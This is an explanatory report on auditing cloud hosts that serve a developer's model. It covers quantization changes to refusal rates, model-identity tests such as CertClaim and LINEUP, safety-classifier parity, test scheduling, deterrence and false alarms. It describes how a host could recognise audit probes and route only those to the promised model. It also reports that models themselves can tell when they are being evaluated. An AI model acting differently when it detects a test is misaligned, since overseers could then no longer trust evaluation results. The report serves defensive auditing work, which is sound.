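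The two studies got different results even for the same model. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 and 21 percentage points less often than the original. In Kaya's, the AWQ copy behaved much like the original, and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts and probably different quantized files.

Kaya attributes the shift to each quantized file's own pattern of rounding errors. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, while reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the estimated shift. When Kaya added half of the real error to Llama, its result on a standard check of text prediction barely changed, but the model complied 5.8 points less often.

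Other results show that quantization has little or no effect on safety in some conditions. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found that a 4-bit method called QUIK lowered a Llama model's human-rated safety by less than 0.5%. On Mistral 7B, though, QUIK lowered the average safety score from 68.7 to 62.2, while AWQ left it at 68.8. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that AWQ and GPTQ copies of Gemma 7B did slightly better than the original on harmful prompts in English but 6 to 7 points worse in Korean, a drop that an English-only parity test would have missed.

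Nearly all of these models have 8 billion weights or fewer, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that cloud providers sell. But the results vary so much between files that a developer should test the exact version a host runs. Quantizing a classifier that is a language model could also change what it blocks, even if the main model stays at full precision.

### Separating permitted changes from faults

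If a developer lets a host serve an 8-bit version of a model, it should compare the host's version with its own 8-bit copy. To do this, the developer needs a current record of every authorised variant. The record should cover the weight file, prompt template, system prompt, sampling defaults, classifier versions, fallback model and exempt accounts, with the dates when each applied. If the record is out of date, the developer may accuse a host of a change that the developer had approved last month, or accept a classifier that it has since withdrawn.

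The record has to identify the exact file, because "4-bit" or even the name of the quantization method is too vague. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild published quantized models from their originals. The 16-bit versions matched exactly, but the quantized ones didn't, partly because the published descriptions left out settings. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, avoids this problem.

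Permitted changes also complicate tests of which model a host is running. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding assistants, whose hosts may switch reasoning on or off, add a system prompt or use official 8-bit weights. A test that compared honest services running Qwen3.5-27B against only the default configuration wrongly flagged 68.6% of them. When the test allowed for all nine permitted configurations, the figure fell to 1.4%. Collecting more data makes the default-only test worse, because a larger sample detects a permitted change more reliably.

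Their method, CertClaim, treats the list of permitted configurations as part of the host's claim. The auditor first runs coding tasks through the promised model in each configuration. It then gives the host similar tasks and compares several kinds of evidence, such as how the assistant moves between editing and testing, how many calls it makes and, for open weights, how probable its tokens are. For each configuration $g$ in the list $\mathcal{G}$, the method combines the evidence into one p-value, $p_g$. It rejects the host's claim only if

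$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} p_g \leq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowed false-accusation rate, usually 5%. If the p-values for three permitted configurations are 0.001, 0.30 and 0.002, the host passes, because the second configuration could explain everything the auditor saw. If the second value were 0.01, the host would fail.

CertClaim combines the evidence for each permitted configuration, so a host can't pass by matching one configuration on coding behaviour and another on token probabilities. It detected a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B in every audit, even when the host served the copy in a permitted configuration. A version that chose the best-matching configuration separately for each kind of evidence detected the copy 66.7% of the time.

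Across 18 combinations of model, coding tool and task set, the false-accusation rate was always statistically compatible with the 5% limit. A randomly chosen substitute looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service about 99% of the time. This fell to about 88% for blends of the promised model with a closely related one. Some of these blends changed the assistant's behaviour less than the permitted changes did.

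The "certified" guarantee covers only false accusations. Lu and colleagues prove that an honest host will fail the audit no more than 5% of the time, provided it keeps to one permitted configuration throughout. A cloud that legitimately served 16-bit weights on some machines and 8-bit weights on others wouldn't meet that condition. The detection rates come from experiments and aren't guaranteed.

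CertClaim can catch a copy whose weights someone has altered to remove refusals. But like the other identity tests, it would probably miss a switched-off classifier for biological weapons, because ordinary coding tasks would rarely trigger that classifier. A developer could add block rates as evidence, since the method can use any score that the auditor fixes in advance. The developer would then need a separate list of permitted configurations for each type of account. Otherwise, a host could leave the classifiers off for the public and still pass, because that configuration is permitted for vetted customers.

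### Sending dangerous-looking prompts through a partner

Testing safeguards requires requests that resemble attacks, so the host's abuse systems may suspend the account or send the prompts to human reviewers. The developer can ask the host not to suspend its test account, but has to make sure that the classifiers still apply to it. The prompts and any harmful answers may also stay in the host's logs.

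Developers can reduce these problems by testing with less hazardous questions. WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test cover dangerous subjects but leave out the most hazardous material. Before Claude Opus 4 launched, Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of the WMDP questions and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test questions, compared with 100% of the questions from an internal trial about planning an attack. Anthropic didn't expect to block every question in the two tests. They still work for a parity test, because the developer only needs to know whether the host blocks the same questions it does.

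Stand-ins are very good at revealing a missing classifier. If the classifier normally blocks 64.6% of them, the chance that it would block none of 20 independent ones is about one in a billion. Stand-ins are much worse at revealing small faults. Detecting a fall from 64.6% to 62.6% with the 80% power used earlier would take about 9,000 prompts per deployment, though comparing matched answers might reduce that number. A host without the latest update might also block every stand-in that the reference blocks but let through a new jailbreak. The developer therefore needs a small set of real attack prompts as well, which it should send only after agreeing with the host on who may read them and how long the host will keep them.

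## Can a host tell when it is being tested?

A developer that asks a host not to suspend its test account reveals which account it uses for testing. If the host then treats that account's requests differently, the test results won't show what customers get.

This can make a passed test nearly worthless. With 89% power, a pass lowered a developer's suspicion that a host was cheating from 20% to about 3%. If a cheating host has an even chance of recognising the whole test, and runs the promised model throughout when it does, the power falls to about 45% and the same pass lowers the suspicion only to about 12%. If the host always recognises the test, the suspicion stays at 20%, no matter how many prompts the developer sends.

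### What gives a test away

Published prompts are the most obvious clue that a host is being tested. Anyone can download EvalScope's 2,000 recorded requests, and Miao and colleagues print all five of their multiple-choice questions.

A host can still recognise new prompts by their type. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, trained a simple classifier of word patterns on several families of probes, such as questions about the model's identity and requests for random numbers. It recognised 98% of the probes and wrongly flagged 1% of real user requests. Those errors would cost a dishonest host very little, since it would only have to run the promised model for an extra 1% of its traffic. Questions about obscure facts, in the style of Fang and colleagues, were much harder to spot. The classifier missed all of them when it had never seen one, but caught 40% after a single example.

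Repeated prompts are another clue that a host is being tested. The audit by Miao and colleagues sends each of its five questions 50 times, which few customers would do. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that sends each prompt only once, partly to avoid detection.

The account may reveal the tester even if the prompts look normal. It may belong to the developer's company, connect from the company's network, or send a burst of requests the morning after every release. Special access can also reveal the tester. For example, if a contract gives the developer log probabilities that ordinary customers can't get, the host can tell which requests ask for them. Cai and colleagues point out that a host could return correct log probabilities only for requests it believes are audits.

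When testing whether a host blocks dangerous requests, the developer has less reason to worry about the host recognising a test by its subject than about it recognising the account or the exact prompts. A host that runs its classifier on every dangerous-looking request, in case the sender is the developer, is doing what the developer wants.

### Special treatment that nobody intended

A host can unintentionally treat a test differently from customers' requests. It may put new accounts on different servers from long-standing accounts, reserve machines for large businesses, or install updates one region at a time. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault affected some users repeatedly and others not at all, so a test from one account could easily have missed it.

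Probes also tend to be short, while much of the cost comes from long conversations. Each request includes the whole conversation so far, and in Tian's eight-turn conversations the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens. A relay that used the promised model for the first four turns and a cheaper one for the rest would cut its bill by 52% to 61%. It would pass any test made up of single questions without having to recognise the test.

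In longer tests, the reference model has to receive the same conversation history as the host's model, because a model's answers depend on that history. When Tian asked Gemma-3-27B for a random digit, its most common answer was 3 in new conversations (94% of answers) and 7 in long ones (77%). A tester who compared long conversations on the host with new ones on the reference would have flagged an honest Gemma host every time.

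A developer can find out whether the account or the prompts explain a difference by varying them separately. It sends two sets of harmful prompts, one published and one new, from both its known test account and ordinary accounts. If the host blocks 99% of prompts from the known account and 94% from the others with either set, the account explains the gap. The developer should then check exemptions, server groups and classifier settings before it suspects deceit.

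If the host instead blocks 99% of the published prompts and 94% of the new ones from every account, it may be recognising the published set. The gap could also arise because the new prompts are harder to catch, or because the classifier's training data included the published ones. The developer can check by sending both sets to its reference deployment. If the block rate there is also lower for the new prompts, by the same amount, the host has probably done nothing unusual.

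### Has anyone actually done it?

Cai and colleagues describe a host that compares incoming prompts with known tests. When a prompt matches, the host answers with the promised model or returns one of that model's stored answers. All other prompts go to a cheaper model. They argue that this would trivially defeat any check based on known prompts, which is true almost by definition. But they didn't build such a host or measure how reliably it could spot a test. Their experiments on partial substitution used random mixing, in which the host doesn't know which requests are tests.

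Miao and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their threat model includes a relay that reads each prompt, picks out likely probes and sends those to the advertised model. Their method of combining p-values helps if the relay misses at least one revealing question. But in their simulations of partial substitution, every request has the same chance of going to the substitute, and they leave relays that recognise tests to future work. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) also lists such adaptive routing as a separate category of fault in hosted models.

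So it looks technically easy for a host to recognize a test, at least when it uses the more distinctive probes, but none of these papers shows a commercial host doing it. Tian didn't test any commercial relays.

Companies in other industries have tailored their behavior to regulators' checks. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found, because this was cheaper than filtering out scams across the whole service.

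In the best-known case, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. In those tests the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, so the software could use clues such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. It ran the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Two Volkswagen models emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

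The researchers didn't need to know how the software worked, because they took their measurements during ordinary driving, when the software had no test to detect. A developer can likewise try to measure a hosted model during ordinary use, although the host can see every request and who sent it.

### Making a test resemble ordinary use

A developer could afford to use a fresh set of private prompts for every test, because new questions can be very cheap. Fang and colleagues generated 3,696 of them for six models for $7.07. They also had a small model reword their questions, and the reworded versions still detected every substitution they tried, with no false alarms.

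*AgentProv* (2026), which describes a test based on how models choose tools, reports a similar result. When random neutral strings replaced every tool's name, the test still accepted all 12 comparisons of a model with itself and rejected all 66 pairs of different models.

According to *AgentProv*, a host can avoid being caught on known probes by preparing answers, but it can't prepare for new ones. New probes therefore protect against a host that relies on stored answers, but a host that also has the real model can answer them correctly if it recognises the type. Once the developer has used a prompt, it is no longer private, because the host has a copy. Fang and colleagues say their method offers no cryptographic security against a host that recognises probes perfectly.

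**Prompts drawn from realistic traffic.** Ordinary conversations are harder to recognise, but they are also less revealing, since most models give fairly similar answers to everyday questions. Tian's method, LINEUP, deals with this by combining weak evidence from several turns of one conversation. After each turn, the tester sends the same conversation to the official model $m$ times. A classifier then scores how much each answer reads like the promised model, and the test ranks the host's answer among the official ones. Ignoring ties,

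$$u = \frac{r + V}{m+1}$$

where $r$ is the number of official answers with a lower score than the host's, and $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the host is honest, its answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

With four official answers, even a host's answer that comes last gives a $u$ between 0 and 0.2, so one turn is rarely conclusive. The test adds up $-2\ln u$ over the turns. If the host's answer comes last on four turns in a row, with $u = 0.1$ each time, the total is 18.4. That exceeds 15.5, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, so the test flags the host.

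On two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, auditing four turns caught 81% of substitutions and flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. The official answers for one Sonnet audit cost about $0.45.

The tester has to collect the official answers at nearly the same time as the host's. In an earlier run, when the official answers were collected two to four days late, the test flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. Partial substitution is harder to catch. In trials on open-weight models, when the relay had a 25% chance of replacing each later turn, auditing eight turns caught only about 35% of cases. When the relay used the scoring classifier to pick the best of eight candidate answers, detection fell from 90% to 78%, so the developer should keep the classifier secret.

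The tester also needs a source of realistic conversations. Tian took opening requests from a public collection of chats and had a small model write the later user messages. Conversations from a developer's own customers would be more realistic, but the developer can't forward them to another company without the customers' consent. Without it, the developer would need to invent conversations that resemble them.

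A developer can test a host as an ordinary customer by opening accounts on the same terms as everyone else and spreading its prompts among them. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a way to check a host's computations, the auditor similarly acts as a normal user and submits random queries. Dangerous prompts are harder to test this way because they could get the accounts suspended. The developer could agree the test in advance with a few people at the host who don't run the serving system and ask them not to pass on the account names, but it would then depend on them to keep the secret. The developer also needs several accounts, because requests from one account may all go to the same group of servers.

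A host can't single out test requests if they are chosen only after it has answered. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which the host attaches a sealed record, called a commitment, to every answer and can't change it later. The verifier then picks real sessions at random and checks their records.

If each check reliably identifies a mishandled request, it takes 29 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a host that mishandles 10% of requests, the lowest rate that *IMMACULATE* assumes for a dishonest host. It takes 299 checks if the host mishandles 1% of requests.

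This is probably the strongest of the four remedies, but it needs the most cooperation. The host has to create the records, and somebody needs permission to examine real customers' requests. On Amazon Bedrock, the developer can't see those requests, so AWS or an independent auditor would have to do the checking. The paper on committed traces also doesn't claim cryptographic security or make any claims about sessions that nobody audits.

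### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues propose a different approach, in which the host knows about the test but not which of its answers the auditor will read. They designed it to help regulators check whether a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, treats two groups equally.

An ordinary audit of this kind is easy to cheat. If the auditor sends 400 cases, half from each group, the company can hide one percentage point of the difference in approval rates by changing two answers. The new protocol makes this harder in four steps:

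1. The auditor and the company agree on a large list of candidate cases.
2. The company runs its model on the whole list and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that fixes the answers without disclosing them.
3. The auditor draws a random sample of cases and fetches their answers by private information retrieval. It sends an encrypted pointer to each answer, and the company's software combines the pointer with the whole table of answers and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. The company never learns which answers the auditor took.
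4. The auditor calculates the difference in approval rates. It also compares a few answers with ones it obtained independently, for instance through the company's public service.

The cryptography is fast enough to be practical. Retrieving an answer from an 8-gigabyte table took less than four seconds. The company also discloses no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which should make the protocol easier to accept.

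The comparison in the last step is what catches a cheat. If the company has changed $m$ of $n$ answers, the auditor has independent answers to $k$ cases, and $q$ is the probability that the company can't tell such a case from the rest, then

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

Hiding the sample from the company should force it to change more answers, because it has to prepare for any sample the auditor might draw. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect on several datasets for a company that wants to hide half of the difference between two groups. On COMPAS, a set of American criminal-justice records, the company has to change 39 of 1,389 answers about race in an ordinary audit. Under the new protocol, they calculate that it has to change 156 of 2,778, twice the share. With 50 independent answers, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%. On a hate-speech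 dataset where one group is very small, it rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for a company to pass with high probability, but it doesn't prove that a company making fewer changes would fail. The 156 changes remove the whole difference between the groups, which protects the company against an unlucky sample. By the same arithmetic, a company willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could change about 78 answers, or 2.8% of the list. That is the same share as in an ordinary audit, and the auditor would be no more likely to notice.

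The protocol would also need changes before a developer could use it on a hosted language model. Suppose the two sides agree on 20,000 prompts, the host answers all of them, and the developer secretly reads 500 of the answers. The host can't give those 500 special treatment, but it knows the entire list is a test. It could run the promised model on all 20,000 prompts, then go back to serving customers the cheaper one.

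To catch this, the developer would have to send some of the same prompts through ordinary accounts and compare the answers. Even an honest host's answers vary from run to run, so the comparison would have to be statistical. The comparison would also fail if the host recognised prompts from the list, which is the weakness the protocol was meant to remove.

Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a company can still manipulate its answers across the whole list. A stronger alternative would be for the host to run the model on encrypted prompts it can't read. They consider this restrictive in practice because computing on encrypted data is slow and often requires changes to the model.

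### When the model recognises the test

Even if the host suspects nothing, the model may behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The best models of the time did much better than chance, though not as well as people. More capable models may well do better.

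Comparing the host with the reference deployment removes part of this problem. If both run the same weights and receive the same prompt, the model should be about equally likely to treat it as a test on both, so the effect mostly cancels out when their results are compared. Each deployment's own score still includes the effect. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests when they look like tests and 95% otherwise would score 99% on both deployments. The developer would correctly conclude that the deployments match, but would overestimate how safe either one is with real users.

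The cancellation can also fail if the two deployments give the model different clues about whether it is being tested. If the host adds a customer-service system prompt, the model may be less likely to treat a harmful request as a test than it would be on a bare reference deployment. With the refusal rates above, this alone could produce a gap of up to four percentage points. A change to the host's system prompt might also weaken refusals only in conversations that seem real, and a comparison based on obvious test prompts would miss it. The developer can reduce both errors by using realistic conversations and giving the reference the same system prompt and tools as the host.

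## When and how often should tests run?

Even with a test that no host can recognise, a developer learns only how the model behaved during the hours when the test ran. Anthropic's routing fault was twenty times as common in its worst hour as at the start, and a developer testing once a month could have missed that hour.

A test is unannounced if the developer doesn't tell the host when to expect it. That alone gives little protection, because a host can predict an unannounced test that arrives every Monday at nine. A test is randomly timed if the developer picks the time at random, so that even a complete record of past tests doesn't help the host guess the next one. Testing is continuous if the developer sends probes steadily, with no long gaps. A developer can combine these properties, for example by telling a host to expect about 240 probes a day at random moments, which announces the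 testing but keeps the times secret.

### How many probes does it take to catch a fault?

Suppose a host mishandles a share $q$ of all requests and can't tell the developer's probes from the rest. Each probe then has a chance of $1-q$ of getting the proper treatment. If the probes are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them do is $(1-q)^n$, so the chance that at least one exposes the fault is

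$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

This formula gives the earlier figures for a 95% chance of detection, which were 29 probes if the host mishandles 10% of requests and 299 if it mishandles 1%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about $3/q$ probes. Anthropic's routing fault on Amazon Bedrock affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, so a 95% chance of catching it then would have taken about 1,700 probes.

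The formula assumes that the probes are independent. If they all reach the same server and one server in ten is faulty, the chance of detection is 10%, however many probes the developer sends. The formula also assumes that the test flags every mishandled answer and never flags a good one. If the test flags only a share $d$ of mishandled answers, $qd$ replaces $q$.

The time to detection also depends on how the developer groups its probes. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, worked this out for a registry that controls which AI agents may contact each other. Auditors pose as ordinary users and check whether the registry follows its own rules. If they send $m$ probes every $\Delta$ hours, the expected time to detection is

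$$E[T] = \frac{\Delta}{1-(1-qd)^m}$$

The denominator is the chance that one batch catches the fault, so the formula multiplies the interval by the expected number of batches.

Take a host that mishandles 5% of requests, a test that recognises 80% of the mishandled answers, and a budget of 240 probes a day. A single daily batch of 240 is almost certain to catch the fault, so the expected time is one day. Ten probes an hour have only a 34% chance per batch, but the expected time is about three hours. (The formula counts whole intervals. For a fault that begins at a random moment, the average wait is half an interval shorter, which makes it about 12 hours for the daily batch and two and a half for the hourly ones.)

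A developer can also work backwards from a deadline. To have a 99% chance of catching this fault within a day, it would need to send a batch of ten at least every two hours.

Laws and colleagues tested their method on a registry that they had programmed to corrupt 30% of requests. They sent four checks every 15 seconds, three of which could expose the attacks used, and the number of detections over a minute agreed with their analysis. By the same analysis, an attacker that wanted a 90% chance of going undetected for one minute against four effective checks every 15 seconds could corrupt only about 0.7% of requests. But in their performance tests, auditing traffic made up a quarter of the total load, and the registry handled about 85% of its usual volume of the most common requests. An extra 240 requests a day would add very little to a large cloud provider's load.

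### Even spacing or random timing?

Suppose a fault at a host lasts six hours, and any test during that time would reveal it. The developer can run at most four tests a day.

If the developer tests every six hours, one test always falls within a six-hour fault. If it tests at fully random times, averaging four tests a day, the expected number of tests during the fault is still one, but the chance of none is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The developer therefore catches the fault 63% of the time.

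A compromise is to divide the day into six-hour windows and run one test at a random moment in each. The fault will usually straddle two windows. If it covers a share $u$ of one window, it covers $1-u$ of the next, and the chance that both tests miss it is $u(1-u)$. This chance averages one in six over all starting times, so the schedule catches the fault 83% of the time. The same reasoning gives the figures for other lengths.

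| Length of fault | Every six hours | One random test per six-hour window | Fully random, four a day on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| 3 hours | 50% | 48% | 39% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 83% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Even spacing is at least as good in every row, because random tests sometimes leave long gaps. The table is calculated for faults that start at a random time, but some faults recur at the same time each day. If a nightly backup overloads a host from 3 to 4 a.m., tests at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. will always miss the problem. Four fully random tests a day would have a 15% chance of catching it each night and about a 90% chance over two weeks. Testing every seven hours instead of every six would also work, since the tests would cover every hour of the day within a week.

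If tests are evenly spaced, a host that knows the schedule could pass every one by running the promised model for fifteen minutes around each test and a cheaper one for the other 23 hours of the day. Running one test at a random time in each window makes this much harder. But a host that recognises a test when it arrives knows that no other will come until the window ends, which on average leaves it half of each window to cheat in.

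Fully random timing closes that gap, because the chance of a test in the next hour stays the same whatever has already happened. Planners call such a schedule memoryless. In an example from *Statistical Constraints* (2014), software assigns five inspectors to a set of sites so that each site is inspected every five days on average. The software rejects any plan in which the intervals between inspections differ significantly from the exponential distribution that memoryless timing produces.

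Regular tests are usually better for catching accidental faults, while randomly timed tests are usually better for catching a host that is trying to cheat. A developer worried about both can run evenly spaced tests from its known account and tests at fully random times from ordinary accounts. The host may recognise the regular tests, but it has little reason to hide a bug that affects all users.

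### What people do with a known schedule

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates several audit schedules against a firm that misreports. The firm files a figure every six months for six years, and the auditor compares some of the twelve reports with the truth. The timetable comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms report on how they moderate content. In the basic case, the firm overstates every figure by five percentage points.

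| Audit schedule | Reports filed before the one that exposes a constant overstatement | If the firm knows which reports the auditor will check |
|---|---|---|
| One audit, of the sixth report | 5.0 | Never caught |
| Every third report | 2.0 | Never caught |
| Four reports chosen at random | 1.3 | Never caught |

The random schedule looks faster than the regular one mostly because the regular one doesn't start until the third report. If the regular audits had started with the first report, they would have caught the firm at once.

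Keeping the schedule secret made the main difference. A firm that knew which reports the auditor would check was honest in those, overstated the rest, and escaped detection as easily under the random schedule as under the others. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random draw private, the auditor caught the firm in all 30 simulated runs, whether it overstated every report or tried to guess which ones would go unchecked.

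They also tried an auditor that starts with two scheduled checks and, after one suspicious gap, checks every later report. Against constant overstatement, this left half as much misreporting unaudited as checking every third report did. A developer could copy this cheaply by running an hour of intensive tests after one odd result. But a firm that knew when the two scheduled checks would happen never triggered the extra ones.

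In another simulation, the firm cut the sample behind its report from 1,000 people to 100. This widened the auditor's margin for chance variation from about 3 points to 10, so a five-point overstatement fell within the margin, and changing when the audits took place didn't help. The remedy was to reject reports based on fewer than 500 people. A host can't shrink a developer's sample directly, but a strict limit on requests per account would have much the same effect.

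These simulations use invented numbers, and the firm follows a plan fixed in advance. They show how a firm could exploit a known schedule, but not how often real firms do.

Air pollution monitoring offers better evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure particle pollution only every sixth day, to save money, and it published each year's calendar in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found that particle pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good.

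The schedule is the likely cause, because little else in a city follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor was retired. On days when the monitors were running, cities were also 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less, which suggests that local governments took part.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a similar but less consistent pattern in fine particles. Pollution rose by about 9% on average when sites on a one-day-in-three schedule were offline, and by about 4% when sites that were supposed to run daily were offline. But only 36% of the intermittent sites had worse air when they were off, and the office stressed that its results don't prove malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA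 agreed to restrict access to the calendar and to screen sites using other measurements.

One of the office's concerns was that state and local agencies, which operate the monitors themselves, could switch one off on a day when they expected bad air. A host that runs a developer's tests on its own machines could likewise run them when demand is low or skip them when it expects bad results. The developer should therefore set the test times itself and require an explanation for any missed test.

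Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging for surprise inspections. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* describes a Danish trial in which unannounced surveys were no more effective than announced ones at detecting quality problems. The trial didn't examine whether the possibility of a surprise visit improved safety culture. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced unannounced visits in 2006, and Australia made short-notice visits compulsory after a trial in 2017.

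A plausible reason for the Danish result is that a hospital can tidy its paperwork in the weeks before a visit but can't do much about its real problems, such as poorly trained staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI developers, arguing that surprise adds little when the thing under inspection is hard to manipulate in advance. It also notes that inspectors of nuclear material, food and drug factories, and British restaurants all make unannounced visits, though that doesn't show the practice works. A host can change which model answers a request in a fraction of a second, so it seems much more like a polluter that can postpone a dirty job than a hospital.

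### How much testing does it take to deter cheating?

A developer doesn't have to catch every day of cheating if the risk of getting caught makes cheating unprofitable. Suppose a host gains $g$ from a day of cheating. With probability $p$ the developer inspects that day and catches it, in which case the host forfeits the gain and loses a further $F$. Honest service earns nothing extra, so cheating is a bad bet when

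$$(1-p)\,g - pF < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{g}{g+F}$$

Suppose a cloud company could save $5,000 a day by serving a cheaper model, but would lose a contract worth $495,000 if the developer found out. An inspection probability above 1% is enough to deter it. A small reseller that could save the same amount would lose only $5,000, because it can reopen under another name, so deterring it requires a probability above 50%. Inspection won't deter a host that has nothing to lose.

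This assumes that an inspection always exposes cheating. If the test catches it only 33% of the time, the developer has to inspect about three times as often. For the small reseller, that would mean more than one inspection a day.

Raising the penalty $F$, through a contract or publicity such as Moonshot AI's planned leaderboard, can therefore be a cheaper deterrent than testing more often. Neither can deter a host from a bug it doesn't know about, though a large penalty does give it a reason to look for bugs.

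The host also has to believe that the inspections will happen. If an inspection costs the developer $50 and catching a cheat is worth $5,000, inspecting is worthwhile only when the chance of cheating is above 1%. A host that worked this out could cheat on just under 1% of days, and the developer would have no immediate reason to inspect. The developer can avoid this by committing in advance to a rate of inspection, for example in the contract, and keeping to it even after months of clean results.

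Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, reach a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which a regulator checks whether companies have removed people's data from trained AI models on request. They prove that the regulator gets better value from its inspections when it discloses how intensively it will inspect, because a company considers this when deciding how far to comply.

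This is consistent with the simulations by Burnat and Davidson, in which disclosure ruined the audit, because their auditor disclosed which reports it would check. Lin and colleagues have the regulator disclose how intensively it inspects. A developer should probably publish how often it tests and what happens to a host that fails, but keep the test times secret.

### False alarms from repeated testing

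False alarms add up when tests run often. If a developer tests ten deployments every hour at a 5% false-alarm rate, it runs 240 tests a day, and about 12 of those tests will raise an alarm even if every host serves the model faithfully. On any given day, each deployment has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. The developer's staff will soon stop investigating, and a host with a real fault can plausibly say that its alarm was another mistake.

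The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. If the chance of any false alarm in a day must stay below 5%, each of the 240 tests can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.02%.

That makes each test much weaker. The earlier test of 100 harmful requests had 87% power against a host that wrongly answers 20% of them instead of 10%. The corrected version raises an alarm at 23 answers instead of 16, which reduces its power to 26%. Hourly testing will still detect a persistent fault, but after about four tests on average instead of just over one, and it will usually miss a fault that lasts only an hour.

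Burnat and Davidson measured a similar delay. One of their simulated firms drew five estimates for each report and published the most flattering. An auditor that checked every third report took 2.7 rounds on average to catch this firm, or 4.2 rounds with a Bonferroni correction for the four audits.

A developer can often do better by repeating any test that raises an alarm, using new prompts. If it acts only when both tests fail, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, or 0.6 false alarms a day across the 240 tests. For the 100-request test above, the power against a lasting fault is still about 76%, and the developer runs only about 12 extra tests a day. But a brief fault may be over before the second test, so the developer should keep a record of unconfirmed alarms and look into patterns, such as several from one host at the same time each night.

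The Bonferroni correction also needs a fixed number of tests, but monitoring can continue indefinitely. One sequential correction gives the $k$-th test a false-alarm rate of 5% divided by $k(k+1)$. The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5% however long testing continues. But with hourly tests, the rate falls below 0.01% by the end of the first day, and after a month the developer would need very strong evidence to raise an alarm.

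For a service that runs for years, it makes more sense to limit how often false alarms occur than to try to prevent them forever. A method from factory quality control, the cumulative sum, does this by adding up evidence across tests. After each answer $x$, the developer updates a running score:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\; S_{\text{old}} + \ln\frac{P_{\text{fault}}(x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

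$P_{\text{fault}}$ and $P_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities of that result from a faulty host and from the reference. In the same example, where the fault raises the share of harmful answers from 10% to 20%, each harmful answer adds 0.69 to the score and each refusal subtracts 0.12. The score keeps falling back to zero on a faithful host but climbs by about 0.044 per request, on average, on the faulty one.

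If the developer raises an alarm when the score reaches 13.5, a faithful host will set off a false alarm no more than once in about 730,000 requests on average. With ten deployments and 100 requests an hour to each, that is at most about one false alarm a month in total. The faulty host would reach 13.5 after roughly 300 requests, or three hours. The method also suits small batches, because evidence from one hour carries over to the next. The developer must choose in advance the size of fault to look for, and much smaller faults may go unnoticed.

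### Retesting after a change

A test result can also go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide how much to invest in a startup, changing only the founder's name and university. Facchini first ran the tests in September 2025 and repeated them in September and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in all. Every model tested gave more money to founders from elite universities.

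A year after the first round, two of the four original models had been retired and another was no longer available through the same service. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same dated name, but on identical prompts the model's preference for elite universities was about four-fifths as large as before, and its overall pattern of bias was significantly different.

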